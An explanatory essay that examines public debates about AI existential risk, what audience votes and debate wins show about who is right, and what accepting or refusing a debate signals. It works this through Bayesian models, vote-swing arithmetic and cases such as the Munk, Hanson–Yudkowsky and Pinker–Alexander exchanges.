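# Public debates about AI existential risk: what winning shows, and what agreeing to debate signals

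## The debates and the two claims made about them

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. People who think this could happen have publicly debated people who think it very unlikely since at least 2008, on stages, on podcasts and in print. At some of these debates, the audience votes on who won. Some onlookers treat those votes as evidence about the danger itself. Some treat a refusal to debate as a sign that the person who refused has a weak case.

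### The disagreement, and why waiting will not end it

Estimates of the danger differ widely, even among people who have argued about it for years. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson puts his below 1 percent. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who debated Hanson in 2024, wrote afterward that his own was around 50 percent. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Axios reported estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and more than 10 percent from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic. These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is for extinction within the next decade, while the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios covers any future in which things go "really,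 really badly".

An ordinary forecasting dispute can be settled by waiting for the outcome, but the dispute over extinction from AI can't usefully be settled that way. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Survival would be little evidence against the pessimists, because someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance also expects humanity to survive.

Ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. If Hubinger's figure is treated as exactly 10 percent over ten years and a sceptic says 1 percent, survival has a probability of 0.99 on the sceptic's view and 0.90 on Hubinger's, a ratio of 1.1. Someone who began evenly split between the two views would end the decade about 52 percent confident in the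 sceptic's. Meanwhile, politicians have to decide what to do, and Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Later events do settle some of the smaller questions. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in writing about whether larger language models would stop failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. According to *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander expected them to and Pinker did not, and the next model succeeded. That counts against one of Pinker's forecasts, but it doesn't settle whether a much more capable machine would kill anyone, and Pinker still thinks most scenarios of that kind are preposterous.

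### The formats

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a fixed statement, called the resolution, and the audience votes before and after. A side's swing is the change in its vote share from the first vote to the second. Organisers commonly give the win to the side with the larger swing, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

A moderated conversation usually has no resolution or vote. The Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate is a moderated conversation despite its name. In the 2026 edition, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson chaired a panel of experts on the future of AI and humanity (American Museum of Natural History, *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, 2026). Smaller groups hold similar conversations online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes one in which four veterans of a 1990s futurist mailing list, including the AI-risk writer Eliezer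 Yudkowsky, debated what AI might bring.

Long podcast debates give two people an hour or more to find out where they disagree. Hanson and Shapira talked for two hours about subjects including economic doubling times, the evolution of the human brain, and whether anyone can align an AI, that is, make its goals match what people want. Afterwards Shapira judged that they had brought out some of their cruxes, "though by no means all". A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. If someone's low estimate of the risk rests entirely on AI improving slowly, the speed of improvement is a crux, and an hour on any other subject will not shift the estimate much.

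Organisers also mix these forms. On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) defended three statements in turn: that superhuman AI is coming soon, that its makers will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. Audience members challenged him one at a time, and the rest voted on when to replace the challenger. These votes measured the audience's patience with a speaker and shouldn't be read as votes on extinction.

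In a written exchange, each side publishes at length and takes days or weeks to reply. Writers can quote their opponent exactly and link to evidence, and readers can check both. Alexander's letter to Pinker reproduces Pinker's argument about the nature of intelligence in full before answering it, which would be hard to do on a stage. These exchanges take time to read, and the magazine Quillette put the reading time of Pinker's reply at 52 minutes.

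### The main events

- Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in writing on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, give the main subject as the likelihood of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody has time to respond.
- On 22 June 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark faced Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the resolution as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* has 67 percent of the audience in favour at the first vote, and The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk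 Debates crowd* (2023) has only 3 percent changing their opinion.
- In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated the programmer George Hotz on a livestream that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted, without a formal resolution.
- Since 2024 Shapira has run Doom Debates, a podcast on which he argues with guests about extinction. The episode list that Shapira keeps in *Doom Debates* for February and March 2026 includes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, the economist Noah Smith and a group of fans of the streamer Destiny.
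- In May 2026 Yudkowsky debated an anonymous challenger who had put $10,000 in escrow to get him there. Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, announced it for his personal YouTube channel, separate from the podcast.

Shapira hosts Doom Debates and also takes a side. The show's stated mission is to raise public awareness of "imminent extinction" and to build "the social infrastructure for high-quality debate". These aims could conflict, because a host who wants listeners to worry has some reason to prefer debates that worry them.

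The most prominent challenge of late 2026 led to a long written exchange instead of a stage debate. On 20 September Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, told Pinker on X that he would debate him "anywhere, anytime". Podcasters and debating societies offered to host. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander answered with his own letter on 6 October, and on 23 November Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which he describes the original challenge as a public debate "with money on the line".

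### The two claims

The letters contain versions of two claims that also come up around other debates on the subject. Stated exactly, they are:

1. The result of a public debate about AI existential risk depends more on the speakers' debating skill and the make-up of the audience than on who is right.
2. A person's choice to accept or refuse such a debate is stronger evidence about the relative status of the two people than about the strength of their case.

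Debating skill here means the ability to persuade an audience of either side of a question, regardless of which side is correct. Status means how highly an audience regards one person relative to another.

Pinker comes close to the first claim when he calls debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He complains that they squeeze a complex issue into two options, reward zingers, engage the psychology of dominance and depend on who turns up. Alexander agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth. Their agreement is some evidence for the point because they are so far apart on the risk, but perhaps not much. Pinker was explaining why he had refused to debate, and neither letter includes data on how debates turn out. Under the first claim, being right can help a speaker, but skill and the audience matter more. Refuting it would require showing that the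 correct side wins fairly regularly, with different speakers and before different audiences.

The second claim concerns what agreeing to debate signals. In economics, a signal is an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see. It is informative only if the act is harder or less attractive for people who lack the quality being inferred. Yudkowsky's challenger evidently thought reluctance to debate signaled weakness, since by Shapira's account he had spent weeks calling Yudkowsky chicken and accusing him of backing out. Refusal could also reflect status, since a well-known person may have little to gain from debating an unknown one, however good the arguments on either side.

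Alexander was unusually frank about his motives. He wrote that he had proposed a debate because the law forbids duels, and that he wanted to make Pinker squirm on stage while trying to reconcile his writing on AI with his "status as one of America's top public intellectuals". The letter is partly a joke, but it suggests that a challenge can be about status even when the challenger thinks he has the better case. Pinker kept up the duel metaphor, writing that he chose to "delope", or fire his pistol into the ground.

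A person can hold either claim without the other. The first gives people a reason to refuse a debate that has nothing to do with status. If debates reward skill more than truth, someone with a strong case but poor debating skills should decline, and their refusal is evidence about those skills.

### Being right, arguing well and pleasing the audience

Much of the confusion about debate results comes from failing to distinguish three things a debate might test: who is right, who argued better, and whom the audience preferred.

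Which side is right depends on the facts and on what the resolution means. The Munk debate was about whether AI research "poses an existential threat", and the resolution didn't specify a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could vote for it in good faith because the expected number of deaths is still very large, or against it because humanity would probably survive. Which side argued better depends on relevance, evidence and how well each side answered the other, and a speaker can do all of that well while defending a false claim. The audience's preference can follow the arguments, but it can also follow a speaker's charm or fame, or the opinions people already held.

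*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) uses satire to illustrate the difference between the first two. Writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins awards and deducts points through the whole correspondence, docks Pinker half a point for length, and has him ahead by two and a half to one. Rand then tells both men that they have wasted their readers' time. The scorecard may be a fair record of who argued better, though that is hard to tell from a satire, but nobody would revise an estimate of extinction risk because of it. Pinker gives a more serious example from his own past. By his account, the only formal debate of this kind he has done was with the science writer Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. He says that his side won and that observers did not find the debate edifying.

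The difference is easier to see in bets, because a bet needs a rule for who gets paid. An outcome bet pays according to what later happens, so it rewards being right. A judged wager pays according to the verdict of appointed judges, who try to decide who is right but have mainly the arguments to go on. The wiki page *Peter Miller* describes a standing offer of this type from the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, on questions unrelated to AI. He will bet $100,000 against anyone who disputes an analysis by his project Rootclaim, with a video debate before mutually agreed judges if events will not settle the question. An audience-shift wager pays according to how far an audience's votes move during a debate, so it rewards persuasion, whether or not it moves people towards the truth.

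Pinker objected to the terms he took Alexander to be offering, and asked whether bets shouldn't be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". That would be good advice on most subjects, but a pessimist who bet on extinction and was right would not be alive to collect.

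## When a debate result is evidence about who is right

Since neither bets nor waiting can settle the question of extinction, debate results may look like the next best evidence. There is a short argument that a win should change a listener's view of the question very little:

1. A win supports a side only if the correct side wins more often than the incorrect one.
2. Speakers differ in debating skill, and a skilled speaker can win from either side.
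3. Listeners cannot check most of what they hear before they vote.
4. So being right adds only a little to a side's chance of winning, and a win should move belief only a little.

The argument doesn't settle how little. That depends on how much being right helps, and people disagree about this.

Optimists think the result of a debate is strong evidence about who is right. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, gives the usual reason, that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. The AI safety company Conjecture relied on a similar idea in a standing offer to debate AI risk in public, writing that debates spread truth by "filtering out weaker arguments". One reader replied that public debates rarely converge on the truth, because many things that sound good on stage fail under careful analysis.

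Having good arguments is not enough to show that a side is right if the other side can match them. In Heckett's example, two economists each give a politician four historical cases that support their side. The politician checks all eight and finds them accurate, but knew beforehand that each economist could find at least four, so the cases are no evidence about who is right.

In the worst case, being right doesn't help a debater win. Alexander described this in an older essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, about reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and that he should keep the view he started with. He limits this to notoriously deceptive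 arguments in fields he knows little about. AI risk may be such a field for many people who watch debates about it.

### A model of truth and skill

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × likelihood ratio

For a win by speaker A, that ratio is A's chance of winning if right divided by A's chance of winning if wrong. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople should choose between rival experts, Goldman (2001) used the same kind of ratio to work out how much evidence one expert's agreement with another adds.

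A simple model supplies the two chances. Let t be the help a speaker gets from being right, and s be A's advantage in debating skill:

- log-odds that A wins = s + t, if A is right
- log-odds that A wins = s − t, if A is wrong

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means a 50 percent chance, and a value of 1 means about 73 percent.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a model of much the same form for debates between AI language models. They gave each language model two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect ones. On that scale, a t of 0.2 is a gap of about 35 points between a speaker's two ratings, and an s of 1 is a skill advantage of about 174 points.

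In the table, t is 0.2 and each side starts with a 50% probability of being right. These numbers are invented to illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real debate.

| A's skill advantage (s) | Chance A wins if right | Chance A wins if wrong | Belief that A is right after a win | Belief that A is right after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31% | 23% | 57% | 47% |
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
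| 1 | 77% | 69% | 53% | 43% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% | 51% | 41% |

If the debaters are equally skilled, a win for A has a likelihood ratio of 1.22, which would raise a 50 percent belief that A is right to 55 percent and a 10 percent belief to about 12 percent. If A's skill is higher by 1, the ratio is only 1.11. Ten years of survival would be about equally strong evidence against Hubinger's estimate of the risk.

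An upset is more informative than an expected win. If the better debater wins, a 50 percent belief in that speaker's side rises to 53 percent, but if they lose, it falls to 43 percent. A listener surprised by the result therefore has some reason to ask whether the weaker speaker had the better case. However, with t at 0.2, no upset can give a likelihood ratio above about 1.49, which would raise a 50 percent belief in the winner's side to 60 percent.

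All of this assumes that the listener knows which debater is better. Suppose instead that one speaker has an advantage of 1 and the listener doesn't know which. If A wins, the listener's belief that A is right rises from 50 percent to 54 percent, while their belief that A is the better debater rises from 50 percent to 73 percent. This is the clearest way a result can depend more on skill than on who is right.

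The argument depends far more on t than on skill. Raising s from 0 to 1 cuts the average movement in belief only from 5 percentage points to about 4. But if t were 1, as large as the skill advantage, a win by the better debater would move a 50 percent belief to 64 percent, and a loss would move it to 19 percent. So a person who thinks debates are good evidence can accept that skill matters, but needs to show that t is large. The size of t depends mainly on what listeners can check.

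### What listeners can check

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which a layperson cannot verify, and exoteric ones, which a layperson can. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric. Even when laypeople accept the evidence, they are also badly placed to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

Goldman thinks a listener who can't tell whether experts' answers are any good can still learn something indirectly from a debate. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers in return, the listener may reasonably take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls the first expert's advantage "dialectical superiority" and says it is more than debating skill.

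I find that distinction hard to apply from a seat in the audience.

 

A former competitive debater observes in *Speculations on improving debating* that debaters can become very good at rebutting even very sensible arguments. Training alone could therefore produce the pattern Goldman describes. Goldman also warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, casting doubt on whether laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgment when experts conflict.

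The best evidence that debate helps people find the truth comes from experiments with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models argue over questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent with no help. Better debaters also gained more from arguing for the correct answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that every AI debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, although stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

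These results may not carry over to a public debate about extinction. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked which quotations came from the story, and told judges to trust only those. A theatre audience has no such tool, and no text contains the answer to whether AI will kill everyone.

What listeners already know seems to matter too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on reasoning questions in which human persuaders convinced 65 percent of listeners when arguing for the true answer and 33 percent when arguing for the false one. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, much higher than in the invented example. But most of those listeners had been confident of their first answers. When the persuaders were AIs, arguing for the true answer gave almost no advantage among listeners who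 had been unsure. Audiences at AI debates may be more like the unsure listeners. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 92 percent of the Munk audience said beforehand that they might change their minds.

### Whether skill and being right go together

The model's assumption that skill is independent of who is right may not hold. Strong arguments can make a speaker look skilled, and the side that is right may attract better speakers.

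Listeners usually judge skill from the performance. A speaker with the facts on their side has better material, gets caught out less often and may sound more confident. A listener who attributes all of that to skill, and discounts the win for it, discards some of the evidence about who is right. Past wins on the same subject are also a flawed measure of skill, because they too may partly reflect being right. With t at 0.2, someone who wins 60 percent of their debates about AI risk could be right and have a skill advantage of about 0.2, or be wrong and have one of about 0.6. Their record on unrelated subjects would be a better guide to skill.

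Researchers who run AI debates can get around this by making each debater argue both sides, as Khan and colleagues did. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used the same method but found that models persuaded better when they argued for what they already believed. Jones and colleagues found that human persuaders, by contrast, did about equally well with answers they had and hadn't chosen themselves. Speakers at public debates on AI risk generally argue for their own views, so listeners don't see how they would have done arguing the other side.

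Speaker selection can have a large effect. In the earlier case, one speaker has an advantage of 1 and the listener doesn't know which. If the better debater is on the correct side 60 percent of the time, a win raises the listener's belief that the winner is right from 50 percent to 59, instead of to 54. If the better debater is on the wrong side 60 percent of the time, a win is very slight evidence against the winner, and that belief falls to 49 percent. A listener who knows which debater is better can use this information before anyone speaks, and the debate then adds little.

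It is unclear whether skilled debaters are more or less likely to be right. Well-informed people may tend to join the side that is right, which would give it more good speakers to choose from. But the people who know a subject best have often spent their time on research instead of public speaking, and a weak position may survive in public partly because it has talented defenders.

Debates over evolution are a useful test because the scientific answer is known. After many years of dealing with such events, Scott (1994) wrote in *Debates and the Globetrotters* that debates in which an evolution supporter got the better of a creationist were "few and far between". Scott described the typical defender of evolution as a well-meaning person who accepted a challenge and then read up on creationism. This is one observer's impression, not a count, but it suggests that a side can have overwhelming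 evidence and still send the weaker debater.

Courts offer a cleaner test of whether the advocate matters when the merits are equal. Philadelphia randomly assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer, and the rest got court-appointed private lawyers, so the two groups should have been about equally guilty on average. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that public defenders cut the murder conviction rate by 19 percent and the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent compared with the appointed private lawyers. Lawyers also investigate and negotiate, so this isn't purely an effect of speaking well. But the choice of advocate made a big difference even though murder trials have rules of evidence and far more time than a stage debate.

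The economist Bryan Caplan was about right when he wrote on Econlib (2015) that winning a debate and deserving to win are correlated, but that the correlation is "far from perfect". In *The case against debate*, the journalist Yglesias (2025) reports that he is rarely persuaded by a clip of someone outdebating an opponent, even when the winner is a gifted debater whose politics he mostly shares.

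### Adding up many debates

Many debates together might be strong evidence even if each one is weak evidence. With equal skill and t at 0.2, each win multiplies the odds that a side is right by 1.22, and each loss divides them by the same amount. A lead of 15 wins would raise the probability that a side is right from 50 percent to just over 95 percent. But the correct side wins only 55 percent of the time in this example, so it would need about 150 debates, on average, to build that lead.

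The debates also have to be independent of each other. Changing the speakers helps, because differences in skill then tend to cancel out, but it does not remove a bias that all the debates share. For example, a new speaker would face all the problems that Talk.Origins Archive's *Debating Creationists* lists among Scott's reasons for avoiding debates with creationists: creationists usually fill the audience with supporters, evolution is hard to explain in a short format, and simple objections to it take a long time to refute.

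A bias shared by every debate on a subject can cancel most of the benefit of a long series. Suppose a listener's uncertainty about that bias follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, t is still 0.2, and the speakers are equally skilled on average. If A's side wins 62 percent of an endless series of these debates, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.22, the same as for a single win between equals with no bias. The series gives a precise measure of the combined effect of truth and bias but does little to separate them.

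Goldman also argues that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are. A second expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Debates have much the same weakness when every speaker on one side repeats the same arguments to similar audiences. Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general. A follower who is good at choosing whom to follow may be an exception, since their choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Repeated debates could similarly keep some value as evidence if the people choosing which arguments to repeat were good judges of them, though speakers may just repeat whatever got applause.

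A shared bias is easier to detect when conditions vary. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Reading only company-sponsored studies, however many, would not have revealed the difference. Results of debates about AI risk could similarly be compared across audiences with different leanings, across formats, and across speakers with known records on other subjects. A long run of wins on Doom Debates would be much weaker evidence than wins across such varied conditions, because Shapira takes part in the debates and the audience has chosen to follow the show.

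## What before-and-after votes measure

The winner of an Oxford-style debate is usually decided by the swing, which is the change in each side's share of the audience vote from before the debate to after it. The swing only partly sets aside the opinions people arrived with, because a side's starting share affects how many people it can win over and how many it can lose. Organisers prefer it to a simple count because it sets those opinions aside, and *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives the same reason for using 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared to study persuasion.

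Intelligence Squared lets people vote for, against or undecided, and measures each side's swing as the change in its share of all votes, including the undecided ones. In an example from *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of the series' results, the side in favour goes from 40 to 45 percent and the side against goes from 35 to 43. The side against wins by 8 points to 5, although the other side still has more support.

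### The advantage of starting behind

Suppose that nobody is undecided, the two teams are evenly matched, and each camp loses the same fraction r of its members to the other. A side with a share p of the vote then loses rp and gains r(1 − p), so its new share is:

p − r(2p − 1)

Any side that starts with more than half the vote shrinks. If r is 10 percent, a side that starts at 67 percent loses 6.7 points, gains 3.3 and finishes at 63.6. Its opponents win the debate, even though neither team argued better. The result would be the same if nobody were persuaded and one person in ten in each camp pressed the wrong button at the second vote.

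The effect persists when some voters start undecided. If both teams win over the same fraction of them, those voters add equally to both shares, and the swing of the side that started behind is still larger by 2r times the original gap. With 60 percent for, 20 percent against, 20 percent undecided and r at 10 percent, the side against would win by 8 points.

To keep a 67 percent share, a majority has to convert opponents at about twice the rate it loses supporters. To keep 90 percent, the ratio has to be nine to one. One reader of Overcoming Bias thought this was fair, and asked why a position deserves 90 percent support if its arguments aren't that much more convincing. That would be reasonable if people had formed their opinions by hearing both sides argue. But people believe many true things because they trust whoever told them, and could not defend those beliefs for an hour against a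 well-prepared opponent.

After winning a debate vote on immigration, Bryan Caplan described the extreme case in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* (Bet On It): "If you defend a position no one initially agrees with, you cannot lose." Strictly, this also requires that no one is initially undecided, because the other side could gain more by winning over undecided voters.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *Debating Economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2009) that if an audience is split 30 to 70 before an evenly matched debate, it should, on average, still be split 30 to 70 afterwards, because rational people can't predict which way new information will move them. When he plotted results from Intelligence Squared, he found that the minority side tended to gain.

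Tabarrok's principle applies to probabilities, but people at a debate cast votes. Suppose 100 listeners each think a resolution is 60 percent likely to be true, and all of them vote for it. If the debate moves half of them to 80 percent and half to 40 percent, their average estimate is still 60 percent, but the vote goes from 100–0 to 50–50. So a swing towards the less popular side doesn't show that the audience was irrational, or that the less popular side argued better.

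### What happens across many debates

Tabarrok doubted the explanation that both camps lose equal fractions, because it implies that opinion drifts towards an even split, whereas the public has reached a consensus on many questions, such as whether voodoo works. His best guess was that many people who first vote "undecided" are lying. About 30 percent of one audience claimed to be undecided on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. He found it hard to believe that so many people had heard nothing to convince them in ten years and then made up their minds that evening.

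His objection to the equal-fractions explanation isn't decisive. A stage debate gives an unpopular view half the speaking time, which it rarely gets elsewhere, so opinion in a theatre could move towards the middle without public opinion following. Sympathy for the underdog is a less likely explanation, at least for this series. According to *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Intelligence Squared reveals the results of the first vote only after the debate, so the audience doesn't know which side is behind.

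*How to win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) found the same general pattern in a larger set of 119 debates. Unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it. The pattern was strongest in debates on science and technology. On politics and economics, a popular position was about as likely to gain support as an unpopular one. The biggest swing in the series was 46 points in favour of "Men Are Finished", and "Ban College Football" gained 37. Most people would presumably have rejected both motions before hearing the arguments.

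The best data come from debates since 2012, for which Intelligence Squared recorded how individual voters moved between the three options. *Winning a Debate* covers 88 debates. In seven of them, the side in favour started with at least 60 percent of the vote, and it lost six. Most sides started with between 20 and 50 percent. The pattern mostly disappeared when neither side started with a large lead, which fits the formula's prediction of a small effect when the gap is small.

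The side *against* the resolution had no obvious disadvantage when it started far ahead, although the arithmetic should work the same way in both directions. The samples are small, so this may be chance. People may also vote for a resolution because they like the sound of it, then change their minds once they understand what it commits them to. Caplan thought this had happened in a debate he lost badly. In Bet On It's *Debate Results*, he reports that his side lost 4 points while the other gained 28. He had worried that a New York audience would first vote according to whether they thought of themselves as pro-immigration, and would notice how radical the resolution was only during the debate.

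The individual votes also show that r usually differs between the two camps. *Winning a Debate* tried a second way of scoring, in which a side wins if it converts a larger *proportion* of both the undecided voters and its opponents. Sides that started with at least half the vote nearly always won on this score, whereas the more popular side should have won about half the time if evenly matched teams typically converted equal proportions. The sides that started with at least half the vote persuaded people at a higher rate than their opponents did, but often not at a high enough rate to keep their share.

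In six of the 88 debates, the two ways of scoring gave opposite winners. In June 2018, for example, the side arguing that safe spaces are dangerous started with 57 percent of the vote to its opponents' 25. It persuaded 39 percent of the undecided voters, while its opponents persuaded 33 percent. It also converted 44 percent of its opponents' supporters and lost 26 percent of its own to them. But its share fell by one point while its opponents' rose by 10, so Intelligence Squared declared them the winners. Scoring by proportions would have avoided this, but it favours the side that starts ahead.

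### Jane Street and the missing voters

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital whether the first to achieve an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly produces better AI, "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the pioneers of farming or industry did. Yudkowsky argued for the resolution and Hanson against it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reported that the vote favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it. He put "won" in quotation marks and added that the result probably showed little about him, because contrarians usually "win" such debates.

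Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost 7, so 20 of the original 85 votes were missing at the end. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether the missing voters had walked out or abstained. A commenter on another forum understood from the recording that they had become undecided.

If 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and 7 of Hanson's left early, and everyone else voted the same way twice, the totals would match the ones Hanson reported without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of the 85 voters had left at random, a split at least that favourable to Hanson would have happened about one time in six. If those 20 people instead stayed and became undecided, the debate did reduce Yudkowsky's lead, but mainly by making people less sure.

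Hanson's own explanation accounts for little of this result, because he was hardly a contrarian in that room at the start. Yudkowsky began with only 52.9 percent of the decided votes. With a lead that small, by the formula, his share would fall only 0.6 points if each camp lost 10 percent of its members to the other. It fell 3.7 points, to 49.2 percent.

Hanson gained votes in the other debate he mentioned, in which he and fellow economist Caplan argued over liberty versus efficiency. Caplan's *The Caplan-Hanson Debate* dates it to 14 April 2009. Caplan led by 42 votes to 10 before the debate and by 25 to 20 after it. Hanson had these figures second-hand, and introduced them with "I was told" in a comment to GMU Econ Society (2009), the student group that had organised the event.

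The vote total in this debate fell from 52 to 45, a loss of 7. A forum comment on the two debates puts the loss at 17, but that is the fall in Caplan's own vote. Drop-out can't explain the whole result this time, because Hanson gained 10 votes, which had to come from people who had backed Caplan or had not picked a side. If both camps had switched at the same rate, about 41 percent of each would have had to switch to produce a shift this large. Starting far behind helped Hanson, but he probably also persuaded people at a higher rate than Caplan did. Even so, more of the audience agreed with Caplan at the end.

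### The Munk vote

Before the Munk debate, the audience favoured the resolution 67 to 33, and 92 percent were open to changing their minds, which the moderator called extraordinary. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* notes that the number who replied is unknown.

Several different results then circulated. The video of the debate ends with 61 percent for and 39 percent against. A commenter on the post, quoting the organisers' updated page, gives the final tally as 64 to 36 but the gain for the side against as 4 percent. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also reported 4 percent in the week after the debate. The result page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now lists a swing of −3 percent and a win for the side against. Three points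 is the better figure because it comes from the organisers and matches the published shares. Rounding could explain the 4 percent figure, as the commenter suggests, because a fall from 67 to 64 in rounded shares could be a real fall of about 2 to about 4 points.

The Hub reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change. It is the smallest share that could have changed sides, and the true share was larger if people moved in both directions. For example, if about 9 percent of each camp had switched, the result would still have been a 3-point fall.

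The table compares the three debates. The last column gives the change the formula predicts if each camp loses 10 percent of its members to the other.

| Debate | First vote | Second vote | Change in the leading side's share of decided votes | Change from an even exchange of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Hanson, 2009 | 42–10 | 25–20 | −25.2 points | −6.2 points |
| Yudkowsky–Hanson, 2011 | 45–40 | 32–33 | −3.7 points | −0.6 points |
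| Munk, 2023 | 67%–33% | 64%–36% | −3 points | −3.4 points |

Two evenly matched teams would have produced roughly the Munk result from that starting position. LeCun and Mitchell's win was therefore expected, and it is very weak evidence that they had the better case or even argued better. The shift was also small compared with other debates. In Drutman's data, the winning side gained an average of 10.3 points among decided voters, and the median gain in science and technology debates was 15.3 points.

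The email vote adds another problem, because people who replied may have differed from people who didn't. If nobody in the hall had changed their mind, but 50 percent of those for the resolution and 57 percent of those against it had replied, the second vote would have come out at 64 to 36.

The error could also go the other way, so the true shift may have been larger than 3 points. The post's author, who thought Bengio and Tegmark had much stronger arguments, counted raised hands among the people seated behind the stage and found almost a tie. The moderator didn't seem to see a clear majority in the hall either. But the people behind the stage were a small part of the audience, and nobody knows how they had voted at the start.

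### How large a shift has to be

A margin of error describes how far a sample is likely to differ by chance from the larger group it came from. If everyone in a hall votes both times, the count is exact for that hall, and the margin matters only for estimating how similar audiences would have responded. If only some people vote the second time, the margin also matters for estimating the views of the whole hall.

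It depends on how many people vote and on whether the same people vote both times. If two separate random groups of n people vote, the 95 percent margin for the change in a side's share is:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the side's shares in the first and second votes. If the same n people vote twice, most of the chance variation cancels out, because anyone who votes the same way both times adds nothing to the change. The margin is then:

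1.96 × √[(c − d²)/n]

In this formula, c is the fraction of people who switched sides in either direction and d is the net change. The table shows the results of both formulas for a fall from 67 to 64 percent.

| Voters each time | Different people | Same people, 9% switch | Same people, 30% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.2 points | ±5.9 points | ±10.7 points |
| 400 | ±6.6 points | ±2.9 points | ±5.4 points |
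| 1,000 | ±4.2 points | ±1.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| 2,500 | ±2.6 points | ±1.2 points | ±2.1 points |

If different people voted each time, a 3-point change would exceed the margin of error only with about 1,900 voters in each vote. About 380 would be enough if the same people voted twice and 9 percent of them switched. The Munk vote falls between these two cases, because the people who replied by email had presumably voted the first time too, but the first result also includes people who never replied.

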